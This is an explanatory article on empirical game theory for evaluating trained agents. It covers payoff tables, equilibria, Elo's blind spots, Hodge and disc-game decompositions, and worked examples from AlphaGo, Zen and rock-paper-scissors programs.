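# Empirical games built from the results of trained agents

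## What an empirical game is and how its payoff table is built

An empirical game is a table of results from computer programs, or agents, playing one another. Each row and column stands for one whole program, and each cell holds the row agent's average result against the column agent. Researchers analyse the table with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. They use it to rank agents, to find cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and to decide which opponents a new agent should train against. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025) surveys more than twenty years of such work on auctions, markets, cyber-security and recreational games.

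A conventional analysis starts from a full description of the game: the players, their strategies, and what everyone receives for every combination of strategies. This is hard to write down for complex games because a strategy, in game theory, is a complete plan that fixes an action for every situation the player could meet. A chess strategy, for example, is an entire way of playing chess. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, illustrate the idea with a game of three moves and two options at each. If the players alternate, the first player has five positions to plan for (the opening, and four that can arise at the third move) and therefore 2^5 = 32 strategies, while the second player has four strategies. That table fits on a page, but no such table is possible for the simulated supply chain that Kiekintveld (2008) studied in *Empirical Game-Theoretic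 Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*. On a quiet day, customers there send about 100 requests and an agent can answer each with any of roughly 2,000 prices, so there are more than 10^300 possible sets of bids for that day alone.

The empirical method treats each finished agent as one strategy. A neural network with frozen parameters counts as a strategy because it has a response, perhaps a randomised one, to every position it can meet, even though nobody could write the plan out. The analyst then ignores individual moves. Each player chooses only which agent to use, and the players make that choice once and simultaneously, so a game of several hundred moves is reduced to a single cell in a table. Game theorists call a game written as a table of one-off choices a normal-form game.

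### Filling in the table

The first step is to choose the agents, which together make up the population. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Each game lasts 1,000 throws, and a program gains a point for each throw it wins and loses a point for each throw it loses. One program always throws rock, another works through the digits of pi, and Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, predicts its opponent's next throw in several ways and follows whichever would have earned the most points so far. A single throw offers three strategies, but over 1,000 throws a program can learn its opponent's habits, and each way of doing so is a different strategy with its own row in the payoff table.

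Next, the agents play each other. A population of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairings, so the 43 programs have 903, and a 44th program would add 43 more. Lanctot and colleagues averaged each cell of the payoff table over 1,000 games.

In many games the two seats are unequal. Black moves first in Go, and White moves first in chess. If the row agent always took the first seat, the table would mix up the agent's strength with the seat's advantage. Suppose agent X wins 70% of its games against Y when X moves first and 40% when Y moves first, with no draws. Whichever agent moves first then appears stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues correct for this in all turn-based games by having each pair play once in each arrangement and counting the two games as one. X's win rate over both seats is (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55, so X is slightly stronger. The game is now symmetric, meaning that both players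 choose from the same list of strategies and the payoffs depend only on which strategies are chosen, not on which player chooses them. Each strategy in the symmetric game has two parts, one for each seat.

Most of the games in this literature are also zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses. The win rates should then go into the table in a form that shows this. Write p(i, j) for the share of games that agent i wins against agent j, with a draw as half a win, so that p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give two conversions:

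- a(i, j) = p(i, j) − 1/2
- a(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j)) ], the logarithm of the odds that i wins

Either way, a(j, i) = −a(i, j), so the table is antisymmetric. The diagonal is zero, and the lower half mirrors the upper half with the signs reversed. A positive entry means that the row agent wins more often than it loses against the column agent.

Subtracting one half keeps the entries on the scale of win rates, so an analyst can average them, but log-odds do not average in that way. An agent that wins 99% of its games against one opponent and 30% against another wins 64.5% when it meets each equally often, but the mean of its two log-odds corresponds to a win rate of about 87%. Log-odds are also minus infinity at a win rate of 0 and plus infinity at 1, and lopsided pairings are common in populations that include early versions of an agent. A common fix is to add a fictitious win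 to each side. The entry for a flawless record then depends on how many games the pair played, and is about 2.4 after ten wins out of ten and 6.9 after a thousand out of a thousand. The advantage of log-odds is their close connection with ratings, which is discussed below.

### Mixtures, best responses and regret

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss (twice the win rate minus one half, a change of scale only), its payoff table is:

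| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A mixture is a probability distribution over the rows, from which a player draws one strategy to play. Take a mixture of one half rock, one quarter paper and one quarter scissors. Against it, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4, and scissors earns −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that does at least as well as any other against that opponent. If both players use this mixture, each averages 0 and could average 1/4 by switching to paper. A player's regret is the most it could add to its payoff by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same, so here each player's regret is 1/4.

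A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixtures, one for each player, at which every player's regret is zero. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players throw each sign with probability 1/3, and every reply to that mixture earns 0. In a symmetric zero-sum table, an equilibrium mixture is one that beats or ties every agent in the table, and Balduzzi and colleagues use this condition to compute it. Such a mixture loosely replaces the best agent when no best agent exists. If one agent does beat or tie all the others, that agent alone is an equilibrium.

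Equilibrium is a standard of safety against the worst opponent, and it can disagree sharply with average results. Uniformly random play breaks even against each of the 43 programs. Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, averaged +288 points per thousand throws across the population because it detected and exploited the habits of weaker programs. None of the 43 beat Greenberg by more than 3.65 points a game. Greenberg and random play are therefore almost equally safe against the worst opponent in the population, but Greenberg scores far higher on average. For this reason, Lanctot and colleagues report both measures, and subtract one from the other when they want a single score.

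### What an Elo rating leaves out

The most familiar way to boil a table of results down to one number per agent is the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each agent i has a rating r(i), and the predicted chance that i beats j is

p̂(i, j) = 10^(r(i)/400) / ( 10^(r(i)/400) + 10^(r(j)/400) ).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls in proportion to how surprising the result was.

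Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings settle exactly when each agent's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. In rock-paper-scissors, rock always beats scissors, always loses to paper, and wins half the time against itself, so its win rates add up to 1.5. Paper and scissors have the same total. Equal ratings predict a win rate of 1/2 in all nine cells, which also adds up to 1.5 in each row. The ratings therefore settle at equal values, and Elo predicts even odds between different signs although the outcome is certain. More games would not help, since the error comes from the form of the model.

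Under Elo's formula, the log-odds that i beats j equal a constant times the rating difference r(i) − r(j), so for any three agents, the log-odds of i over j, j over k and k over i sum to zero. The same 2018 paper proves that ratings can reproduce a table exactly if and only if this holds for every triple. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where each sign beats the next 90% of the time, the three log-odds are about 2.2 each and sum to 6.6, so ratings can't reproduce the table. Ratings capture the transitive component of a table, which is the part explained by differences between single-number ratings, and leave out the cyclic component.

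### The measured table, the listed agents and the whole game

An empirical payoff table relates to three different games, and people often mistake conclusions about one for conclusions about another. The underlying game includes every strategy its rules allow. The restricted game lets players choose only among the agents listed in the table, and its payoffs are their exact expected payoffs. The empirical game is an estimate of the restricted game from a finite number of plays. Other authors use "meta-game" for the empirical or the restricted game, and Kiekintveld calls the restricted game "constrained".

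The rock-paper-scissors programs illustrate the differences between the underlying, restricted and empirical games. Lanctot and colleagues estimated how many points per game each program loses to its most damaging opponent. The average loss was 316.1 when they chose that opponent from the 43 programs. They then trained eight new opponents against each program, using two learning algorithms with four lengths of memory, and the average loss to the best of these was 420.3. The increase is a measure of the difference between the restricted and underlying games, and probably an underestimate, since eight learners cannot cover all the ways of playing a thousand throws. The result for the random program shows the difference between the empirical and restricted games. No opponent can win against truly random throws in the long run, but the program's measured loss to its worst opponent was 1.2 points,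 because taking the maximum of 43 noisy averages selects the luckiest opponent.

Kiekintveld states that a player's regret in the restricted game is a lower bound on its regret in the underlying game, because adding strategies can only add opportunities to gain. A restricted game can therefore refute a proposed equilibrium of the underlying game but cannot confirm one. For example, if the restricted game contains only rock and paper, always playing paper is an equilibrium with zero regret, but adding scissors raises that regret to 1. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) note that an agent that looks dominated could still belong to a cycle of which the population contains only a part.

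The survey by Wellman and colleagues lists four ways in which an empirical game differs from the situation an analyst cares about. First, the simulator may be an approximation. This is a serious problem for a model of a financial market, but not for Go, where the program that runs the match applies the actual rules. Second, the table covers only a small subset of the possible strategies. Third, the table treats an agent's behaviour as a single choice, although the agent acts over time and responds to what it observes. Each cell records who won and by how much on average, but not the position that decided the game, so ideas that refer to particular positions, such as whether a player would carry out a threat, have no meaning in the table. Fourth, the payoffs are estimated from samples, so they have sampling error.

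Flattening causes another problem when agents change between games. TacTex, the top-scoring program in the supply-chain tournaments of 2005 and 2006, kept information from one game to the next and adapted within a round. Kiekintveld's simulations ran each game in isolation, so the TacTex row describes a version without that ability. Similarly, if an agent keeps learning after the table is finished, its row describes only the version that was tested.

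These departures call for different remedies. Playing more games reduces sampling error but doesn't supply a missing strategy. Adding new agents enlarges the restricted game but also creates new cells to fill. Even if every listed pairing is measured without sampling error, the table will still reflect any errors in the simulator.

### More than two players

A payoff table for k strategies has k² cells with two players and k^m cells with m players, which soon becomes unmanageable. If the players are interchangeable, the payoff to a strategy depends only on how many players use each strategy, so the table needs only one row for each combination of counts. The number of combinations is the binomial coefficient C(m + k − 1, m). *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of three strategies and six players, which need 28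 rows where the ordinary table has 3^6 = 729 cells. Researchers call the compact version a heuristic payoff table because the strategies in its first applications were heuristics, or hand-made rules of thumb.

The survey contains a complete small one. Three bidders compete for three items, which an auctioneer sells one after another, and the highest bidder pays its own bid. Each strategy is to bid a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of the bidder's holdings: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The survey's authors simulated each combination 10,000 times. Ten head-counts do the work of 27 cells. The entry for two bidders at 0.3 and one at 0.5, for instance, gives 44.7 to each of the two and 44.2 to the third. Sorted by what a bidder's two opponents do, the payoffs are:

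| The two opponents bid | Payoff for bidding 0.3 | for bidding 0.5 | for bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| both 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| both 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

The first row gives a bidder's payoffs when both opponents bid 0.3, so it tests whether "everyone bids 0.3" is an equilibrium. Switching from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the payoff from 51.5 to 44.2, and switching to 0.7 lowers it to 28.9. Nobody gains by switching, so the regret is zero and "everyone bids 0.3" is an equilibrium. "Everyone bids 0.5" is not, because a bidder who drops to 0.3 earns 36.9 instead of 36.8. That difference is so small that a sampling error could make "everyone bids 0.5" a second equilibrium.

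The expected payoff against opponents who mix strategies is an average across the table's rows, weighted by each row's probability. If two opponents each independently choose 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, a bidder faces two 0.3s a quarter of the time, one of each half the time, and two 0.5s a quarter of the time. Bidding 0.3 then earns 44.45 on average, and bidding 0.5 earns 40.7.

The auction also shows how to test a restricted equilibrium against a strategy outside the restricted set. The survey reports a simulation of a fourth strategy, 0.4, against two bidders at 0.3. It earned about 50.5, less than the equilibrium payoff of 51.5, so a bidder would not gain by switching to 0.4. The table doesn't show whether a bidder would gain by switching to 0.2.

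Even compact tables grow quickly, and one for six players and ten strategies has 5,005 rows. Analysts who cannot simulate every row either work with an incomplete table, which may still be enough to check a particular equilibrium, or fit a statistical model to predict the missing payoffs.

### From bidding programs to neural networks

Games defined by a restricted list of strategies go back at least to Armantier and colleagues in 2000, according to the survey. The earliest table estimated by simulation that its authors could find is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on bidding for places in a supply chain. The following year, Walsh and colleagues at IBM studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, introduced the heuristic payoff table, and argued explicitly for searching for equilibria in simulated data. *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic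 Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) gave the approach its name. "Empirical" marked the contrast with the deductive style of most game theory at the time.

Much of the early evidence came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games to which research groups submitted programs. In its supply-chain game, six manufacturers buy components and sell computers over 220 simulated days. In 2003 early orders were cheap and drove up prices for later buyers, so the entrants moved round by round towards buying most of their components on the first day, before they knew anything about demand. *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle and colleagues, 2005) describes the entrants as moving towards an equilibrium that was unprofitable for everyone. The research group's own program, Deep Maize, then introduced a preemptive strategy that neutralised the early buying, and by Kiekintveld's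 account all the manufacturers earned more in the new equilibrium. An analyst whose payoff table covered only the earlier entrants would have predicted the unprofitable equilibrium.

Building a payoff table for this game took a lot of computation, because one simulation needed about seven hours of processor time. Five strategies can fill six seats in 210 ways, counting only how many seats each strategy takes, so running 30 simulations of each would take about 44,000 hours. Kiekintveld reduced this to just over 7,000 hours by treating the game as having three players who each control two manufacturers, which leaves 35 combinations. Using more than 1,100 games among five programs from the 2006 competition, the analysis found one equilibrium without mixing, and it contained three different programs: Deep Maize, PhantAgent and the tournament's winner, TacTex.

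In all this work, people wrote the strategies by hand and then built the table. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, made it practical to produce new strategies on demand. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a loop called policy-space response oracles, where "policy" means an agent's way of choosing actions. The loop starts with one agent that plays at random. An algorithm computes a mixture of strategies from the current table, and a learner trains an approximate best response to that mixture. The new agent is added to the table after simulations against the agents already there, and the loop repeats. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) continues this line of work, using large language models to generate the policies. Researchers at DeepMind meanwhile used payoff tables to examine agents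 they already had, including successive versions of their Go program.

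## Seven versions of AlphaGo and the program Zen: finding a cycle in the table

AlphaGo, which DeepMind announced in 2016, was the first program to beat a professional Go player in an even game. Its policy network proposed promising moves, its value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and its rollouts estimated the same chance by playing the position out with quick, crude moves. To measure what each of these three main components contributed, DeepMind built seven versions with different combinations of them. It published a table of their results against one another and against older programs, including the commercial program Zen. Each program had at most five seconds per move. White received 7.5 points for moving second, so no game could end in a draw.

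Two papers from 2018 treated these published results as an empirical game, without playing new matches. Tuyls and colleagues looked for cycles, and Balduzzi and colleagues tested an extension of Elo ratings. The table below gives the percentage of games that the row program won against the column program. R stands for rollouts, V for the value network and P for the policy network.

| | R+V+P | R+P | V+P | R+V | V | P | R | Zen |
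|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R+V+P (full AlphaGo) | – | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| R+P | 5 | – | 61 | 87 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| V+P | 1 | 39 | – | 65 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 84 |
| R+V | 0 | 13 | 35 | – | 71 | 52 | 100 | 92 |
| V (value-only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | – | 70 | 78 | 40 |
| P (policy-only) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 48 | 30 | – | 78 | 100 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 22 | – | 6 |
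| Zen | 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 60 | 0 | 94 | – |

The seven AlphaGo versions can be ranked so that each beats every version below it, and adding a component to any version produced one that beat the original. Zen doesn't fit into this ranking because it forms a cycle with two of the versions. The value-only version beats the policy-only version in 70% of games, the policy-only version beats Zen in every game, and Zen beats the value-only version in 60%. This is the only cycle among the eight programs, and Tuyls and colleagues point out that it appeared when they added a program unrelated to the others.

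### How many games support the cycle

DeepMind published a 95% confidence interval for each win rate but not the number of games. For small samples, the interval and the rounded win rate together reveal that number. The published limits fit a standard formula, the Wilson score interval. For a program that won all n of its games, the formula gives a lower limit of n/(n + 3.84). The policy-only version's record against Zen has a lower limit of 65%, which fits seven games (64.6%) but not six (61%) or eight (68%). The game counts that Tuyls and colleagues give for other pairings, between 63 and 133, also fit the formula. Applied to the three pairings in the cycle, it gives:

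| Pairing | Score | 95% interval for the winner | Chance of a score at least this good between equal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only beats policy-only | 19–8 | 52–84% | 2.6% |
| Policy-only beats Zen | 7–0 | 65–100% | 0.8% |
| Zen beats value-only | 3–2 | 23–88% | 50% |

The cycle therefore depends on a five-game match that Zen won by one game. If Zen had lost one of its three wins, the value-only version would have beaten both others and there would be no cycle. If all true win rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, there is about a 64% chance that the true win rates of the three pairings form this cycle. Tuyls and colleagues computed confidence bounds for two trios of AlphaGo versions, but at the same margin of error, their formula gives no guarantee for a pairing with five games.

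The policy-only version's 7–0 score against Zen is puzzling for a different reason. That version won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, which DeepMind rated about as strong as Zen, and only 55% against Pachi, a much weaker program. DeepMind rated Zen 371 points above the policy-only version, which implies that Zen should lose only about 11% of their games. At that rate, the policy-only version would win seven straight games about once in seven million attempts. Perhaps Zen had a particular weakness against this opponent, or perhaps something was unusual about those seven games, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

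### Replicator dynamics

Tuyls and colleagues studied the programs three at a time with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology. It imagines a large population in which each member uses one of the listed agents. Agents that do better than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. If x(i) is the share of the population that uses agent i, the rate of change of x(i) is

x(i) × [ agent i's average payoff against the population − the population's average payoff ].

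The model represents a payoff table as a flow, with an arrow at each possible combination of shares. An agent with a share of zero stays at zero, so no new strategies appear. The flow doesn't describe how DeepMind developed AlphaGo.

For full AlphaGo, V+P and R+P, every path that starts with some full AlphaGo ends with the whole population using it. For R+P, V+P and R+V, the paths curve on their way to R+P. When Tuyls and colleagues replaced R+P with full AlphaGo, the paths became straighter, because the stronger program's pull outweighed the differences between the other two. They suggest that curvature might measure an agent's strength.

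In the trio with Zen, by contrast, shares that start equal circle a central point without settling. The policy-only version grows fastest at first because of its perfect record against Zen. As it becomes common, the value-only version gains by beating it. Once the value-only version dominates, Zen gains in turn, and Zen's larger share then helps the policy-only version again. The central point is a Nash equilibrium of the trio's table, with all three agents in the mixture.

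### Separating the cycle from the ratings

A flow diagram shows that a table contains a cycle but doesn't measure how much of the table the cycle accounts for. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) measure this with the Hodge decomposition, which splits an antisymmetric table into a transitive component and a cyclic component. It needs four definitions, given here for a table of n agents with payoffs a(i, j):

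- The **gradient** turns a list of ratings r into a table: grad(r)(i, j) = r(i) − r(j).
- The **divergence** turns a table into a list of ratings, by averaging each row: div(A)(i) = (1/n) × the sum of a(i, j) over all j.
- The **curl** adds up the payoffs around a loop of three agents: curl(A)(i, j, k) = a(i, j) + a(j, k) + a(k, i).
- The **rotation** averages the curl over every possible third agent: rot(A)(i, j) = (1/n) × the sum of curl(A)(i, j, k) over all k.

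The decomposition is A = grad(r) + rot(A), where r = div(A). This follows from averaging the curl over k. The first term stays a(i, j), the second averages to r(j), and the third averages to −r(i). The rotation is therefore a(i, j) − [r(i) − r(j)], the part of a(i, j) that the difference in ratings does not account for. The two parts are also orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them cell by cell and adding up the products gives zero. Their squared sizes therefore add up to the squared size of the whole table, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

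This version assumes that every pair of agents has a payoff. When some pairs have never played, a third part can appear, which captures cycles that go around the missing pairs. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) avoids the third part by modelling a hidden payoff for every pair, even those that have never played.

The trio with Zen is small enough to work through by hand. The 7–0 score has infinite log-odds, so the calculation uses the win rate minus one half:

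| | Value-only | Policy-only | Zen | Rating (row average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.033 |
| Policy-only | −0.2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.100 |
| Zen | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.133 |

Around the loop from value-only to policy-only to Zen and back, the payoffs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The curl is their sum, 0.8, and dividing by three gives a rotation of 0.267. The table then splits as follows:

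| Pairing | Payoff | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only against policy-only | 0.2 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
| Policy-only against Zen | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Zen against value-only | 0.1 | −0.167 | 0.267 |

With three agents, the cyclic component has the same size on every edge of the loop. Here the squared payoffs sum to 0.30 and the squared cyclic components to 0.213, so the cyclic component accounts for about 71% of the table's sum of squares. The rating differences give the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

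The equilibrium also differs from the ratings. It puts weights of 0.625 on the value-only version, 0.125 on the policy-only version and 0.25 on Zen. In a cycle of three, each agent's weight is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two. The value-only version gets the most weight because the match between the other two has the largest margin, 0.5. The policy-only version has the best average but the least weight. Its large margin over Zen raises its average, but also means that a small weight on it is enough to keep Zen from beating the mixture. This table has only one equilibrium, though some tables have several. The weights are no more certain than the cycle, because reversing one game between Zen and the value-only version would give the value-only version all the weight.

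Full AlphaGo won every game against the value-only and policy-only versions and 99% of its games against Zen, so once it is added to the table, the equilibrium puts all its weight on full AlphaGo. The results among the original three programs are unchanged, so their cycle remains, but it no longer affects the equilibrium. The cyclic component's share of the squared size also falls from 71% to about 23%. The 71% figure therefore reflects the choice of those three programs and doesn't measure how cyclic Go is.

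### The disc game and multidimensional Elo

A single number per agent can't represent a cycle, but two numbers can. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc. The payoff to an agent at v = (v1, v2) against an agent at w = (w1, w2) is

v1w2 − v2w1.

This equals v's distance from the centre, times w's distance, times the sine of the angle from v to w, measured anticlockwise. An agent therefore beats every opponent that is less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and agents farther from the centre win and lose by larger margins. Rock, paper and scissors fit at three points spaced evenly around a circle. The cyclic part of the Go trio fits the same way, since three points 0.555 from the centre and 120 degrees apart give 0.267 on every edge.

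Larger tables may need several disc games. The Schur decomposition, a result from linear algebra, breaks any antisymmetric table into a sum of disc games in which each agent has a separate position in each disc. Eight agents need at most four discs. The largest discs alone often approximate the table well, just as a few principal components can summarise a large data set. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) lists three uses of this decomposition: rating players, training diverse populations and picturing strategic trade-offs.

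Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) show that a disc can also represent a table without cycles. If the table consists entirely of rating differences, it fits in a single disc, with its agents along a straight line that misses the centre. Applying the Schur decomposition to a whole table can therefore mix ratings with cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend removing the ratings first and decomposing only what remains. This may approximate the table less closely, but the ratings keep their simple meaning as average performance.

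Their multidimensional Elo works in this way. Each agent i has an ordinary rating r(i) and, in the simplest version, a position (c1(i), c2(i)) in one disc. The predicted log-odds that i beats j are

r(i) − r(j) + c1(i)c2(j) − c2(i)c1(j).

After each game, the ratings change as in ordinary Elo. The positions also move in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate, but with a learning rate one-sixteenth as large.

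Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ordinary and multidimensional Elo to the results of all eight programs. For the trio in the cycle, the win rates were:

| Pairing | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only against policy-only | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy-only against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value-only | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo gets two of the three winners wrong because, when every pairing has equal weight, it ranks agents by their total win rates. If a program's game against itself counts as one half, the policy-only version's win rates against the eight programs add up to 3.11, the value-only version's to 2.67 and Zen's to 2.31. DeepMind's published ratings reverse this order, with Zen at 1888, the value-only version at 1655 and the policy-only version at 1517. DeepMind's calculation included opponents outside this group of eight, such as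 Crazy Stone, which beat the policy-only version 92% of the time. The choice of opponents can therefore reverse an Elo ranking even when the results among the ranked agents stay the same.

The square root of the sum of squared errors over all cells of the table was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo. This corresponds to a typical error per pairing of about 11 percentage points for Elo and 5 for multidimensional Elo. Some improvement was inevitable because multidimensional Elo uses three numbers per program, or 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings, although its constraints leave fewer of them free to vary. The comparison also used the same results to fit both models and to measure their error, so it shows that one disc can describe the cycle, but not that multidimensional Elo would predict new games better.

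In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) forecast each game from the games before it. Statistical tests rejected Elo's model in all eight of their data sets. Even so, plain Elo predicted better than multidimensional Elo in Renju (a board game), tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft, where the data covered thousands of players who averaged between about 40 and 200 games each. Multidimensional Elo did better in Hearthstone, a card game, where the data covered 27 competitors with about 4,600 games each. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data. A richer model can represent more patterns, but it needs many games per player to learn them, and until then its errors hurt its predictions more than oversimplification hurts Elo's.

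### Additive is not the same as transitive

The word "transitive" has two meanings in this literature. Ordinarily, results are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) use the word for a much stricter property, that every payoff equals a difference between two ratings. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, call this stricter property additive. Every additive table is transitive in the ordinary sense, but the reverse isn't true, so a non-zero cyclic component proves only that a table isn't additive.

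Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of games. There is a clear order and no cycle. The payoffs are 0.1 for A against B, 0.1 for B against C and −0.1 for C against A, so the curl is 0.1 and the cyclic part is 0.033 on each edge. The cyclic part accounts for 11% of the table's squared size. It is not zero because additive payoffs would make A's margin over C twice its margin over B, and here the two margins are equal.

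For three agents, the cyclic component is the average of the three payoffs around the loop, while a cycle exists only if all three payoffs have the same sign. In the Go trio, if Zen had lost 2–3 to the value-only version instead of winning 3–2, the payoffs around the loop would be 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. There would be no cycle, but the cyclic component would still account for 40% of the squared size.

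The choice of scale can also create a cyclic component. Suppose that Elo's formula holds exactly and that A beats B and B beats C with odds of three to one. A then beats C with odds of nine to one. The log-odds are additive, so the cyclic component is zero on that scale. The win rates minus one half are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, which are not additive, so on this scale the same table has a cyclic component of 0.033 on each edge, as large as in the previous example.

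Statisticians have tests for whether a table departs from additivity by more than chance would explain. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) finds the best-fitting ratings, then adds up the squared differences between the observed average results and the rating differences, giving more weight to pairs with more games. The paper's use of "cyclical" can mislead, because it covers any trio with a non-zero curl, including trios with a clear order such as the 60% example.

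In a rough version of this test, the Go trio's curl of 0.8 is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, even if each game has the largest variance possible for a win-or-loss result. The evidence that the trio's win rates aren't additive is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a cycle, which depends on one game. The evidence against Elo's formula is weaker than the evidence against additivity, because three agents whose win rates fit the formula exactly can have a curl of up to 0.5 on the win-rate scale.

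Elo can put agents in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. If the narrow win rates are 55% and the wide one is 95%, player 1's win rates add up to 1.60 and player 2's to 1.90, counting one half for each player against itself. Elo therefore rates player 2 higher, although player 1 beats both other players.

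They propose instead to apply the Schur decomposition to the whole table of log-odds, without removing ratings first. They prove that a single disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, apart from borderline cases. Some cycle passes through every agent if the centre of the disc lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the agents, and the agents have a strict order if it lies outside. At most one disc in the decomposition of a table can be transitive.

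In a transitive disc, each agent's position translates into two ratings, a strength s and a positive consistency c. The predicted log-odds that i beats j are

c(i) × c(j) × [ s(i) − s(j) ].

The stronger agent is always the favourite, and the consistencies determine by how much. A consistent agent reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If every consistency is 1, the formula reduces to Elo.

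This rating reproduces the 60% example exactly. A win rate of 60% has log-odds of 0.405. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 0.203, 0 and −0.203, and consistencies of 1, 2 and 1. The log-odds are then about 0.405 for each pair: 1 × 2 × 0.203 for A against B, 2 × 1 × 0.203 for B against C, and 1 × 1 × 0.405 for A against C. In this rating, B's greater consistency explains the part that is cyclic in the Hodge decomposition. But with only three agents, one disc can fit any table of finite log-odds, so a perfect fit is no evidence that consistency is a real trait of the agents.

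Bertrand and colleagues tested the method on larger tables by hiding 20% of the entries and predicting them from the rest. Averaged over a collection of games, their discs predicted the hidden win rates better than multidimensional Elo did, with fewer numbers per agent. They also tested artificial tables that blended an Elo game with a cyclic disc game. In an equal blend, the mean squared error was 0.036 for Elo, 0.034 for one disc and 0.0025 for two discs. One disc barely improved on Elo because it can represent an order or a cycle but not both.

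Bertrand and colleagues also applied the method to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft tournament games. For chess, the largest disc was fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. For StarCraft, the result was less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. They call a game transitive if its largest disc is transitive, so the smaller discs could still contain cycles. Players who meet 80 times are also unusual and may be more evenly matched than most.

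*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) identifies another problem with the largest-disc approach. In one example, a game that is cyclic as a whole, the decomposition still predicted some winners wrongly after three discs, one of which was transitive. The paper proves that cyclic discs alone can represent the winners in any such game. It therefore proposes a different decomposition, with one disc that must be transitive and others that must be cyclic. This decomposition is meant to predict who wins each pairing, whereas the Hodge decomposition is also meant to account for the size of every margin.

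## Twenty Atari agents: ratings that ignore duplicate entrants

In the Go results, Zen ranked above or below the policy-only version of AlphaGo depending on which other programs were in the table. Rankings can also change when someone enters the same agent twice. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) show this with three agents in a cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. Every agent's average is then zero. Adding a second copy of C gives:

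| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now looks like the best agent and A like the worst, although all three play as before, because the copy is one more opponent that B beats and A loses to. Elo ratings shift in the same direction. If each agent in the cycle beats the next 90% of the time, copying C lowers A's rating and raises B's, each by more than 60 points.

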